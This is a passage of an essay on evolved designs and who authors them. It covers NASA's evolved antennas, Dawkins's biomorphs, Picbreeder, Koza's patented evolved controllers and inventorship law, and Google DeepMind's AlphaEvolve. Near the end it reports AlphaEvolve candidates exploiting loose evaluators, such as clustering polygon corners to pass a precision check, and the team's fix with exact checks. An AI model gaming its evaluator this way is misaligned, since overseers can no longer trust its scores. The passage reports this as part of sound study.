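Derek Linden, the team's antenna specialist, told Microwave Journal that evolved antennas look "crazy and haphazard" but had nearly always worked as simulated when first built. His company, JEM Engineering, was promoting the method, so he was not a neutral source, though the ST5 measurements agree with his claim.

### Later spacecraft, and circuits in 2025 and 2026

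NASA used evolved antennas again on its LADEE spacecraft, which orbited the Moon in 2013 and 2014. Kuroda, Allard and colleagues (2014) report in *Comm for Small Sats* that all three of LADEE's antennas were evolved. IRIS, another NASA spacecraft launched in 2013, also used an evolved antenna. The LADEE engineers listed their antennas as a risk before launch because the designs had never flown. They monitored the antennas' performance throughout the mission, and the problems they had feared did not occur.

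In-flight checks found that the gain patterns had shifted slightly from the modelled ones, so the ground tests and models had not captured everything. Kuroda and colleagues say the shift made little difference because the spacecraft had plenty of signal to spare.

Hardware designed by algorithms has also entered use outside antennas. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system built on language models, had proposed a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit, which Google adopted for a forthcoming AI chip after verifying that it still worked correctly. Much other work is at an earlier stage. *SPECS* (Gençer, Uhlich and colleagues, 2026) evolves both the wiring and the component values of analog circuits. It beat earlier methods at producing circuits that output the square, cube, square root or cube root of their input, but these are benchmark problems, far from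 practical use.

### What adoption adds

The team adopted the antenna by offering it for flight, much as a minister adopts an aide's speech by delivering it. They could expect credit if it worked and blame if a satellite lost contact. They had measured its behaviour first, so they knew what they were vouching for. Layzell, by contrast, had kept his radio only as evidence for an argument.

Adoption after testing cannot be enough to make someone a designer, though. NASA's managers approved the evolved antenna, and they had also accepted the contractor's helix. They took responsibility for using both, and nobody would say that they designed either. If Lohn, Hornby and Linden have a better claim than the managers, it must rest on what they did before the tests: choosing the kind of antenna, writing the score, and seeing that four arms would not do for the new orbit. (US patent law asks a narrower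 question about who conceived an invention, which matters for the controller that Koza's group patented.)

People in the project and the wider field have described this division of work differently. "We told the computer program what performance the antenna should have," Lohn said in NASA's announcement. By his account, people specified the antenna's behaviour and left its shape to the program. JEM Engineering went further in its announcement, calling the process "independent of a human engineer", which is hard to reconcile with the redesign. Chabuk, writing about evolutionary design in general, calls it "genuine human-machine collaboration", in which a person defines the problem, the search space and the fitness function. That description fits ST5 better, although it doesn't settle how much of the result belongs to the person.

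Before each run, the team fixed the type of antenna, the construction commands, the simulator and the scoring method. They expected an antenna that met the mission's requirements and got one, but its shape was a surprise. Lohn and colleagues called it "organic-looking" and thought an expert would probably not have produced it. It only mildly surprised Linden, who had been evolving wire antennas since the 1990s and was used to odd results. After ST5, the group evolved an antenna element for a planned NASA relay satellite, TDRS-C. The evolved design met the requirements for both of the element types in the specification.

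## Pictures evolved by eye: biomorphs and Picbreeder

The ST5 team could write down what a good antenna does, but nobody has a formula for an interesting picture, so people who evolve pictures usually choose the parents of each generation by eye, a method called interactive evolution. The person sees every generation but can still be surprised. Lehman and colleagues give an example in their anecdote collection, just after mentioning that one might expect fewer surprises from this method than from a run left unattended for two weeks.

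### Nine genes and a drawing rule

The biologist Richard Dawkins made the method famous with a program he described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), his book on how natural selection builds complex things by small steps. The program draws a line, splits its end into two branches, splits each of those in two, and so on. Nine whole numbers, which Dawkins called genes, control the drawing. Some affect the angle or length of branches, and the ninth sets how many times the branching repeats. He called the figures biomorphs.

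Each child has the same genes as its parent except for one, which is higher or lower by 1. A biomorph can therefore have 18 different children. Dawkins looked at a litter on the screen and chose one to be the only parent of the next generation. He could change what he was looking for at every step.

Dawkins had hoped for willows, cedars and perhaps deer antlers. But after a while the branches began to cross each other, the figures stopped looking like trees, and one reminded him of an insect. From then on he bred from whichever child looked most like an insect. A lineage he later reconstructed goes from a single dot to an insect in no more than 29 generations.

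Dawkins wrote that nothing in his 20 years of programming had prepared him for what emerged on the screen. Yet he also wrote that he had made the drawing rule symmetrical partly because he hoped to evolve animal-like shapes. These statements are hard to reconcile, and he may have remembered his expectations as narrower than they were. Either way, the symmetry he built in makes a tangle of lines look much more like an animal.

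His program did not yet record the genes of what it drew, so he lost the insects. He tried to breed them again from the same starting genes, using printed pictures of their ancestors as a guide. Several times he came close and then went astray. He eventually bred some insects again, but could not tell whether they were the same ones. Although he had written the whole program and this time knew exactly what he wanted, he still had very little control over the result.

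### Did he find the insects or make them?

If each gene can take any whole number from −9 to 9, there are 19⁹ = 322,687,697,779 possible settings, and the program draws a definite figure for each. Dawkins concluded that breeding a new biomorph feels like creating it, but that the breeder is finding a figure that already existed in a mathematical sense. He still called the process creative, because nobody could find a particular biomorph by searching aimlessly. He argued that when a space is large enough, an effective way of searching it becomes "indistinguishable from true creativity".

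How large the space must be depends on who is searching it. A computer that drew a million biomorphs a second would draw them all, including the insects, in less than four days, but nothing would make it stop at the insects. Dawkins had to reach the insects and notice that they looked like insects, and the size of the space only makes reaching them difficult. His first success was also not an effective search for insects, since he wasn't looking for any until one began to appear.

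The argument that the insects already existed would also apply to a poem. A poem of 600 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, is one of 27⁶⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁸⁵⁹. In principle, someone could list them all alphabetically, and the list would include the poem before anybody wrote it. The generative artist Jon McCormack has made a similar calculation for pictures, which *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) repeats. The number of possible pictures of 500 by 400 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, has 1,444,944 digits. These pictures include a version of every photograph ever taken. If things that were already possible could only be found, and not made, nobody would ever have written a poem or composed a photograph. So the argument cannot show that Dawkins didn't make the insects.

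Dawkins still had less direct control than a poet. A poet who wants a harder sound can replace a word with a fair idea of what the new one will do to the line, while Dawkins had to wait for a child with longer legs if he wanted them. This is only a difference of degree, because poets also try out lines and reject most of them. It also shrank once Dawkins had written down the insects' genes, since he could then recreate the insects whenever he liked.

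Dawkins also has a claim to authorship that a poet lacks, because he wrote the rule that turns nine numbers into a figure and so determined which figures were possible. That rule also affects how often each figure turns up. According to *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, a study of biomorphs, random mutation produces some shapes many orders of magnitude more often than others, and it strongly favours simple ones. In the study's simulations, a moderately fit shape that arose often could take over a population ahead of a fitter shape that arose rarely. A breeder can choose only from the figures on the screen, so Dawkins influenced the insects first by writing the program, before he knew they were possible, and then by breeding them.

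### A car from a stranger's alien face

In August 2007 Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida (UCF), and his students opened Picbreeder, a website where anyone could breed pictures. A small neural network draws each picture by taking every point's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returning a colour. The network's nodes compute simple functions. For instance, a node that computes the bell curve e^(−x²) gives about 0.78 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so any pattern built only on that node has matching left and right halves. A node that computes a sine function produces stripes.

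The user sees 15 pictures and picks one or more as parents. The program mates and mutates their networks, sometimes adding a node or a connection, so the pictures can become more complex. People usually tire of selecting like this after 10 to 20 generations, which had limited earlier systems. Picbreeder let users publish a picture and anyone else continue from it, which Stanley's group called branching.

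Stanley branched from an alien face that another user had bred. His university reports that he wanted more alien faces (UCF, 2015). While he was choosing parents, he noticed that the eyes had moved down the face and now looked like wheels. He changed his aim and soon had a picture of a car. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* dates the episode to 2007.

Other well-known Picbreeder images came about in a similar way. A picture of a skull took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and users had picked them because they liked them, not because they wanted a skull. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) set six Picbreeder images as goals. They ran the same algorithm on the same kind of network, but replaced the human user with a program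 that favoured candidates resembling the target. The runs reproduced the simpler images, but with much larger networks than the originals, and never produced the more complex ones.

An automatic score for resemblance is a poor substitute for a person with a plan, who might see that a picture of a dish could lead to a skull. But Woolley and Stanley also report from experience that Picbreeder users who set out to breed a butterfly or a flower generally failed, while novices with no particular aim often found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations.

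### Many selectors, one picture

By August 2010 the site held more than 7,500 published pictures, and 88.1% of them branched from another picture. Secretan and colleagues give these averages:

| | Average |
|---|---|
| Generations in the session that produced the published picture | 20 |
| Generations in the picture's whole ancestry | 151 |
| Earlier sessions in its ancestry | about 10 |

By these averages, the person who published a picture supervised about 13% of the generations that led to it. But the number of generations is a crude measure of contribution. Stanley's short session, for example, turned a face into a car. Ten earlier sessions may also have involved fewer than ten people, since some users contributed repeatedly to the same lineage, and one user published more than 2,500 pictures.

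A comparison by Secretan and colleagues gives a better idea of what the selectors contributed as a group. They replaced human choices with random ones and let the program evolve pictures for about as many generations as real Picbreeder images had taken. The results had smooth curves and regular patterns, unlike pictures made by colouring each pixel at random, but they did not resemble anything familiar. Much of the order in Picbreeder's images therefore came from the network encoding, but it took human choices to produce recognisable skulls, cars and faces.

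This doesn't settle how to divide the credit among the humans. Secretan and colleagues say that branching preserves "individual ownership and creative autonomy", because each user alone decides how to develop a copy, while the original stays unchanged. The site also records who bred each ancestor. They contrast branching with the Living Image Project, where the public voted on which pictures should breed. Each generation needed 300 votes, and the project produced only 25 generations in 14 months. Voters with different tastes could cancel each other out, and no voter could say that a picture had turned out as they chose.

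In *Stigmergic dimensions of online creative interaction* (2013), Jimmy Secretan puts more weight on the group. He compares Picbreeder's users to termites, which coordinate by responding to what other termites have already built. Users hardly communicated except through the pictures, and he concludes that successful collaboration there "does not require shared intentions". Co-authors of a book normally know they are writing it together, but when someone bred the alien face, nobody was planning to make a car. A folk song is a closer comparison, since each singer changes it a little and nobody can say which of them wrote it. But Picbreeder kept a complete record of who chose what, so people could check it and still disagree about who the author was.

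The makers of the software also have a claim to authorship. Secretan and colleagues acknowledge that whoever chooses the functions in the networks influences which patterns appear. They picked functions that produce symmetry and repetition, and avoided the blurs and fractals that some other evolutionary art programs use to get attractive pictures sooner. When blurs and fractals are built in, more of a picture's beauty comes from the programmer and less from the person choosing.

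Artists who bred their own work often wrote the software or collaborated on it, as well as selecting which forms to breed, but the results still surprised them. William Latham, who bred three-dimensional sculptures on an IBM computer, described them as his software's creations and had not foreseen their variety. Dawkins more than once put quotation marks around "my" when he wrote about his insects.

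Some evolved art also involves a lot of human work after the evolution. In 1999 a group of musicians and developers worked with the computer scientist Peter Bentley on dance music. According to Lehman and colleagues, the program scored short samples by how closely they resembled number-one dance hits. A musician then chose among the evolved samples and combined them into a piece, which was professionally produced. The musician arranged the samples directly, as any composer might, regardless of who counts as their author.

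### The part of the picture nobody chose

Picbreeder's users normally saw only pictures, not the networks that drew them. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues show how much the pictures left out. They rearranged the network that draws the skull into layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layout but random connection strengths, or weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights little by little to reduce the error, until its skull looked identical to the first.

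Each node in such a network computes a value for every point of the picture, so its output can also be displayed as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate nodes correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the nodes' pictures are a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry seems not to appear until the final layer. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained copy, changing a weight just distorts the image.

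The comparison covers the skull and two other images, and it does not show that evolution as such produces tidy networks. Kumar and colleagues expect that evolutionary algorithms aimed at a fixed target would often produce messy ones too, and the oversized networks in Woolley and Stanley's experiment support this expectation. The result matters for authorship because two very different mechanisms can produce the same picture, so someone who approves a skull by looking at it has not chosen between them.

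The users nevertheless affected how the networks were organised. A mutation in a well-organised network is likely to give a coherent variation, such as a skull with a wider mouth, which somebody may want to breed from. The offspring of a messy network are mostly spoiled pictures, so people tend to abandon them. Over many generations, choosing by eye can therefore favour orderly networks even though nobody looks inside. Lehman and Stanley (2026) give this kind of explanation in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They also repeatedly retrained networks on one part of a picture, towards a variation and back again, and checked what happened to the rest. The Picbreeder networks preserved the rest much better than trained copies did, provided the variation suited the way the network was organised.

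So the users helped cause the skull's internal order, but they did not intend it, and most did not know about it. Picbreeder later added a viewer that shows the network and lets users change its weights and connections. A user who found the weight for the mouth this way and set the mouth to the width they wanted would control that feature much as a potter controls the width of a bowl.

### What Dawkins and Stanley fixed, and what they did next

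Dawkins fixed the drawing rule, its symmetry, the nine genes and the size of each mutation. He expected the drawings to look like trees and was surprised when some looked like insects. He changed the program to keep a record of every biomorph's genes, and published the insects in his book as evidence of what selection can do in small steps.

Stanley's group fixed the functions, the way networks grow and the screen of 15 pictures, but let each user choose the goal. Stanley expected more alien faces, but got a picture of a car. This led him to devise novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that favours candidates that differ from earlier ones, regardless of how close they are to a goal. He later developed it with Joel Lehman, and they wrote a book about the idea, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*.

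## Koza's controller patent: whom the law names as inventor of an evolved design

A patent application has to name an inventor. In January 2005 the US patent office granted patent 6,847,851 to Martin Keane, John Koza and Matthew Streeter for controllers that genetic programming had produced. The three men did not mention genetic programming in the description or in any of the 50 claims, the numbered sentences that define what a patent protects. It appears only in the list of earlier patents, which includes several of Koza's own on the method.

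### The controllers

Keane, Koza and Streeter, in *Apparatus for improved general-purpose PID and non-PID controllers*, explain what a controller does with the example of a car's cruise control, which adjusts the flow of fuel to close the gap between the car's speed and the speed the driver has set. Engineers call the controlled system the plant. Most industrial controllers are of a type called PID, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. In the version that matters here, the controller's output is

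u = Kₚ(b·r − y) + Kᵢ ∫(r − y) dt − K_d (dy/dt)

where r is the target and y is what the plant is doing. The first term responds to the present gap, the second to the gap accumulated so far, and the third to how fast the plant is changing. Someone has to choose the four numbers Kₚ, Kᵢ, K_d and b, which is called tuning. In a 1995 book, Karl Åström and Tore Hägglund gave formulas for all four. The formulas use two measurements of the plant: the strength of feedback at which it starts to oscillate (Kᵤ) and the period of that oscillation (Tᵤ).

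The first invention in the patent keeps this layout and adds a correction to each formula. The new rule for the proportional term is

Kₚ = 0.72 Kᵤ e^(−1.6/Kᵤ + 1.2/Kᵤ²) − 0.001234000198 Tᵤ − 0.000006117274273

For one test plant, with Kᵤ = 8.08 and Tᵤ = 3.62, Åström and Hägglund's formula gives Kₚ = 4.861, and the correction lowers it to 4.857. The correction to Kᵢ, −0.0685 Kᵤ/Tᵤ, matters more because it lowers Kᵢ by about 6%, from 2.66 to 2.50.

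The second invention is a set of three non-PID controllers. Each passes the output of a complete Åström-Hägglund controller through an additional network of blocks. One block multiplies its signal by e^(log Kᵤ), which a human designer would be unlikely to write because it equals Kᵤ if the logarithm is natural.

Keane and his co-inventors judged the controllers mainly by an error measure that gives more weight to errors that last:

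ITAE = ∫ t·|r − y| dt

An error ten seconds after the target changes counts ten times as much as the same error after one second. On 18 additional plants, the average errors were as follows, as a percentage of the error with Åström and Hägglund's controller:

| Controller | After a change of target | After a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Improved PID | 89.7% | 95.6% |
| First non-PID | 64.1% | 84.9% |
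| Second non-PID | 84% | 90.6% |
| Third non-PID | 81.8% | 94.2% |

### What the team supplied

Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, writes that evolved controllers are built from parts control engineers commonly use, such as integrators, differentiators, amplifiers, adders and lags. The program combines them into an expression that acts on two signals, the target and the plant's output. The user also provides the fitness function. The two new inventions came from runs that each took 29 days on a machine with 1,000 processors.

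The team almost certainly supplied the Åström-Hägglund controller as well. All three non-PID designs contain the whole controller, including constants such as 0.72 and −1.6, and random variation would not have produced the same constants three times.

Koza emphasises how little knowledge of a field the user needs. When his group evolved lens systems, they took the building blocks from the standard format for listing a lens's surfaces and materials, and used no optical theory or rules of thumb to choose them. Needing so little expertise makes genetic programming more appealing, but it also weakens anyone's claim to have invented what the program produced.

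Koza's group also patented the method. *Method and apparatus for automatic synthesis of controllers* (Bennett, Keane and colleagues, 2006) describes a procedure that automatically determines both a controller's layout and its numerical values. Koza and Keane are named on both patents, but the other three inventors of the method are not named on the controller patent, and Streeter is named only on the controller patent. So the group treated developing the method as separate from inventing the controller it produced.

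The law required the applicants to name the inventors, and the three men named themselves. Koza later told the law professor Ryan Abbott that the team's lawyers had advised them to consider themselves the inventors, although he thought a computer had created the whole invention. Lawyers had begun to discuss such cases by about the time Koza's team filed, when Vertinsky and Rice's *Thinking About Thinking Machines* examined what machine inventors would mean for patent law.

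### Koza's criteria for competing with humans

Koza calls an automatically produced result "human-competitive" if it meets at least one of eight criteria:

1. It was patented in the past, improves on a patented invention, or would qualify today as a patentable new one.
2. It is at least as good as a result that a peer-reviewed journal once published as new science.
3. It is at least as good as a result in an archive kept by an internationally recognised panel of experts.
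4. It is publishable as new science, regardless of how it was produced.
5. It is at least as good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made steady progress.
6. It is at least as good as a result that people considered an achievement when it was first discovered.
7. It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
8. It wins, or holds its own in, a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

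Koza's eight criteria for a human-competitive result concern the quality of the result, not how much a person contributed, so an engineer could put years of knowledge into a fitness function and still get a human-competitive result. Koza counted 76 such results by 2010, including NASA's ST5 antenna. Of the 31 that involved patents, 29 matched or infringed an earlier patent and two were patentable new inventions, both in the controller patent.

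In 1917 George Campbell patented a ladder-shaped circuit that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. Koza's group specified how a filter of this kind should perform and let genetic programming design it. The best circuit in the first generation had a single capacitor, but the final one had seven rungs, each with an inductor and a capacitor. Koza says that the final circuit infringes Campbell's patent, although the patent had expired long before, so nobody could have sued. Someone who arrives at a patented design independently still infringes the patent.

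Koza's group gave an evolutionary program the design problems solved by six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001 and by six patented lens systems. Only one evolved circuit and one evolved lens system infringed the earlier patents. The others either used the same principle in an arrangement outside the patent's wording or solved the problem differently. Koza's explanation is that a patent protects one solution among many, and nothing in the program favors the one a person happened to think of.

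Infringement was more common among the older inventions. According to *Genetic Programming is an Automated Invention Machine*, an earlier list had 21 results related to existing patents, and 11 of them infringed. That list included the six recent circuits, one of which infringed, so 10 of the other 15 must have infringed. Perhaps the early patents more often cover the simplest way of doing a basic job, which a search is likely to find.

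### What conception means

In US law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. Conception means forming in one's mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention. Courts treat an idea as definite enough if a person with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research or experiment. A general goal or research plan does not qualify. Someone who only makes another person's idea work for the first time, which lawyers call reduction to practice, is not an inventor.

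Suppose an engineer writes a fitness function for controllers, runs the program for a month and recognises the winner as a good design. Before the run, she has only a goal and a research plan. She knows what a good controller should do and how she will search for one, but not its layout or constants. Ordinary skill would not supply those, which is why she needs the month of computing.

During the run, the winning design appears in the computer's memory. Nobody has it in mind, so nobody has conceived it.

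After the run, the engineer reads the design, tests it and finds that it works. She now has a definite idea of the complete controller and could tell another engineer how to build it. The hard question is whether she conceived it or only learned about it. If a colleague had handed her the same design, she would have learned it from him, and he would be the inventor.

### When conception comes with the first working example

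US courts accept that conception sometimes cannot happen until the invention exists. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, decided the leading case in 1991. It concerned the gene for erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells. A scientist at another company had planned a way to search for the gene before a scientist at Amgen isolated it. The court held that a plan for finding a gene of unknown structure was not conception of the gene. Conception and reduction to practice both occurred when the gene was isolated, so Amgen won.

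Before the run, the engineer with the fitness function is like the scientist with the plan, and has conceived nothing. After the run, she is like the scientist who isolated the gene, and on this reading she conceives the controller when she sees what it is and that it works.

A case about the drug AZT had the opposite result. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome thought of using it against HIV and sent it to government researchers for testing. In 1994 the same court held that, for most of the patents in dispute, the company's scientists had conceived the treatment before anyone knew whether it would work, so the testers were not inventors of it. But those scientists already knew which compound they meant, while a person who starts an evolutionary run usually doesn't know what design it will produce.

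The doctrine also requires the inventor to recognise what they have. Someone who produces a new substance by accident may be its inventor if they notice it and understand that it is useful, but not if they throw it away unnoticed. The erythropoietin case doesn't show that recognition is enough on its own, because Amgen's scientist had also isolated the gene.

### The controller patent, claim by claim

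US law determines inventorship separately for each claim. Claim 1 covers a PID controller whose proportional term follows the formula containing 0.001234000198. It is hard to believe anyone had that number in mind before the run. If Keane, Koza and Streeter conceived this controller, they did so by reading and testing the program's output.

Other claims are much broader. Claim 36 includes none of the evolved constants and covers any apparatus in which a second controller takes the output of an Åström-Hägglund controller and subtracts its own output from it. Keane and colleagues had compared the three non-PID designs the program returned, noticed that all of them contained such a subtraction, and claimed the shared feature on its own. The team, not the program, made that generalisation. They probably also had the idea of building on an Åström-Hägglund controller before any run began.

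The three men therefore have a better case for the broad claims than for the exact formulas. A court might still accept them as inventors of both.

### Thaler and DABUS

Unlike Koza, the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler refused to name himself as inventor. In 2018 and 2019 he applied for patents on a light that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention and a food container with a fractal-shaped wall. He named as inventor DABUS, a system of neural networks he had built, and said it had produced both inventions on its own. DABUS is not an evolutionary algorithm, but the legal issue is the same.

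R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* reports that the US patent office refused because conception is a "mental act" and a machine has no mind. The European Patent Office and the authorities in Australia, South Korea, Taiwan, New Zealand and Canada also rejected DABUS as an inventor. South Africa granted a patent, but without examining whether the invention deserved one. Three courts explained their reasons in rulings that matter here:

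| Court | Ruling | Bearing on the person who used the system |
|---|---|---|
| US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, August 2022 | The Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which means a human being | Left open whether people can patent inventions they make with the help of AI |
| UK Supreme Court, December 2023 | An inventor must be a natural person, and owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to the patents | Said the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a tool |
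| German Federal Court of Justice, June 2024 | Only a natural person can be an inventor | Allowed Thaler to name himself, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention |

The German court came closest to treating the person who set the problem as the inventor. It held that significant human influence on the result is enough for inventorship, and doubted that any existing system finds inventions without human preparation. But the German patent office does not check whether the named inventor is the right one, so the ruling allows Thaler to be named without confirming that he conceived anything in the American sense.

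R&D World notes that the US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's patent case in April 2023. In March 2026 the Court also declined his parallel copyright case over a picture that he said an AI system had made. These refusals left the rulings against him in place. They do not help someone like Koza, who names himself as the inventor and may have to defend that claim.

### The patent office's guidance of 2024 and 2025

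In February 2024 the US patent office issued guidance on inventions made with AI. It borrowed a test that courts use for joint inventors, which requires a person to have contributed significantly to the conception of each claim. Presenting a problem to an AI system was not enough, and recognising that the output was an invention was generally not enough either, particularly if its usefulness would have been apparent to anyone with ordinary skill. However, a person could qualify by wording a prompt to draw out a particular solution, by designing or training a system for a specific problem, or by significantly improving on the output.

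Under this guidance, our engineer would have had to rely on what she did before and after recognising the winner. A fitness function that only stated the goal would probably have counted as presenting a problem, but one designed to lead the search towards a certain kind of controller might have counted as a significant contribution. Toffoli's camera engineer, who had to reward every step towards a lens and a shutter, would have had a better case than someone who scored only the finished photographs.

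The office withdrew this guidance completely in November 2025. Under the replacement, AI systems are tools, like laboratory equipment or software, and the test for joint inventors applies only when more than one human contributed. If only one person is involved, the office asks whether that person conceived the invention in the traditional sense.

This made the rule simpler but less helpful for evolved designs. Calling the program a tool rules it out as a co-inventor but leaves open whether the person using it ever had the definite idea that conception requires, and whether having it only afterwards is enough. The office's guidance also does not bind the courts, so a rival trying to invalidate a patent could still argue that the named person conceived nothing.

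### For and against naming the person who set the problem

An engineer who sets up the run and understands the outcome is the first person to have a definite idea of the design. Nobody else thought of it earlier, so the usual objection to someone who only recognised an invention does not apply. The erythropoietin case shows that courts can accept conception at the end of a search, and under US law the way an invention was made does not count against its patentability.

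Patentology (2018), a blog on patent law, supports part of this argument. It denies that machine-learning systems produce novel outputs independently, and calls the contrary view a fundamental error in Abbott's work. If the program is no more an inventor than a microscope is, it cannot take its user's place as inventor. But the blog also grants that running a program can result in a patentable invention, and asks who, "if anyone", the inventor would be, so ruling out the program is not enough to make a person the inventor.

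Abbott argues in *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016) that in some cases a computer, rather than a person, meets the requirements for inventorship. His test in *Everything Is Obvious* is whether the machine would qualify as the inventor if it were human. Koza's filter shows why this is plausible. If he had told an employee only which frequencies the filter should block, and the employee had come back with Campbell's ladder, we would call the employee the inventor, not Koza.

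The comparison with an employer only partly weakens Koza's claim to be the inventor, because he chose the parts the program could use, the way it altered candidates, and the test that decided between them. An employer doesn't usually make these choices for an employee. Still, Koza couldn't tell from them what the circuit would look like, and conception depends on that. Much of the recognising was also automatic, since the program used the fitness function to rank the candidates and put the best one at the top before anyone read the final printout. In Dawkins's program, by contrast, Dawkins picked out the insects by eye alone.

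Abbott wanted the law to name the computer as inventor and give the patent to its owner. Science Codex's *Computers should be able to hold patents* reports his warning that people would otherwise take credit for inventions that are not theirs. The DABUS rulings have blocked this approach in most of the places where Thaler tried it. If no person conceived the design, it has no legal inventor, and nobody can validly patent it in the United States.

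Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Applicants need not explain how they arrived at an invention, and the only hint of evolution a reader would see in the controller patent is some oddly exact constants. Applicants who disclosed that a design had evolved could lose a patent they would have kept by not mentioning it. This is a practical reason to accept the person who set up the search and understood the result as the inventor, though it doesn't show that this person conceived the design.

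Under present law, the person's argument for being the inventor is reasonable but uncertain. It is stronger if they shaped the search towards a particular kind of solution, or drew something from the result that the program had not supplied, as with the broad claims in Koza's patent. If they only stated a goal and accepted the top candidate, the argument depends almost entirely on whether recognising an invention counts as conceiving it. The DABUS courts held that the inventor named on the application must be human, but they did not have to decide that question.

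### What Koza's team fixed, and what they did with the controllers

Before the runs, the team chose the fitness function and the building blocks, which almost certainly included Åström and Hägglund's controller. They wanted controllers that outperformed the established ones, and found them. Koza does not describe any particular controller as a surprise, but he found it noteworthy that, across several fields, building blocks taken straight from ordinary engineering practice were enough.

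Keane and Streeter signed their rights over to Koza the day before they filed the application in July 2002. The patent lapsed in January 2017, about five years early, because nobody paid the fee to keep it in force.

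## Evolution with language models: AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer

Koza's genetic programming altered programs by randomly swapping and changing pieces of them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, uses a large language model to rewrite programs instead. The model is trained on a large amount of human writing, including code and mathematics, so its changes draw on the work of strangers to the user. The user still writes the scoring rule, but more people now have some claim to the result.

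### One pass through AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, sum up the division of labour in a diagram: a human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?" The user supplies an evaluator (a program that scores candidates), a starting program with the parts to be evolved marked, and a description of the problem. The description can include hints, equations or whole research papers. The system then repeats these steps:

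1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs, their scores and the user's description into a prompt.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of some lines to find and the lines that should replace them.
4. The system applies the edits to the parent, which produces a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it, often starting with easy tests so that bad candidates drop out early.
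6. The system stores the child in the database with its scores.

The program's text is the genotype and the evaluator is the fitness function. The model mutates programs, and performs crossover when it draws on several at once. The first version used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one for most proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ones. To preserve variety, the database uses both separate populations and a method based on MAP-Elites, the algorithm that produced the elbow-walking robot.

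The evolved program is often a search program rather than the mathematical object the user wants. It gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to find the best object it can, and its score is the score of that object.

### Forty-eight multiplications

The best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the ordinary way takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 56 years nobody found a method that used fewer than 49 for real or complex numbers and could also be applied to blocks. AlphaEvolve then produced a program that found one with 48 for complex matrices. The saving grows when the method is applied to blocks, so multiplying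 two 16 × 16 matrices takes 48² = 2,304 multiplications instead of 49² = 2,401.

The starting program was a standard one that adjusts a list of numbers step by step until they describe a valid multiplication method. After 15 mutations it had a different adjustment rule, added random noise, and penalised numbers that were not whole or half numbers. Novikov's team had asked in their prompt for solutions close to whole numbers, and the model turned this request into the penalty. Their evaluator also rounded every number to the nearest whole or half number to make sure that the method was exact. The team had specified much more than "use fewer multiplications", though nothing they wrote contained the 48-step method.

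Some of AlphaEvolve's products are much easier to understand than Thompson's circuit. One is a rule for choosing which machine in a Google data centre should run a job. If the job needs a fraction c of the machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the rule is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job would take half of each gets −3. If the job would take 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory, the score is −5.25. The last two terms penalise this imbalance, which could leave memory that no job can use because the processor is full. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. They preferred this approach to a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug the result.

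### Sixty-seven problems and some leaky evaluators

The most thorough account of AlphaEvolve in mathematics is *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), in which Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems and reported failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but that his team got comparable ones in a day or two, often without being experts in the field.

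The mathematician Terence Tao, one of the four authors, describes in *math discovery at scale* (2025) how candidates exploited the evaluators. In one problem, the team wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. Their first evaluator accepted distances that agreed to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. Four points in a tiny cluster are practically the same distance from any point elsewhere, so they passed. William Punch's algorithm had treated carbon atoms in much the same way.

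The team fixed this by using exact numbers, or intervals certain to contain the true value, and by assuming the worst wherever a measurement was uncertain. They took the same approach to the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can go round a right-angled corner in a corridor. A candidate describes the sofa's position only at separate moments, so the sofa could pass through a wall between two of them. The evaluator therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that the team could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best possible sofa and found new designs for variants of the problem, such as a three-dimensional one.

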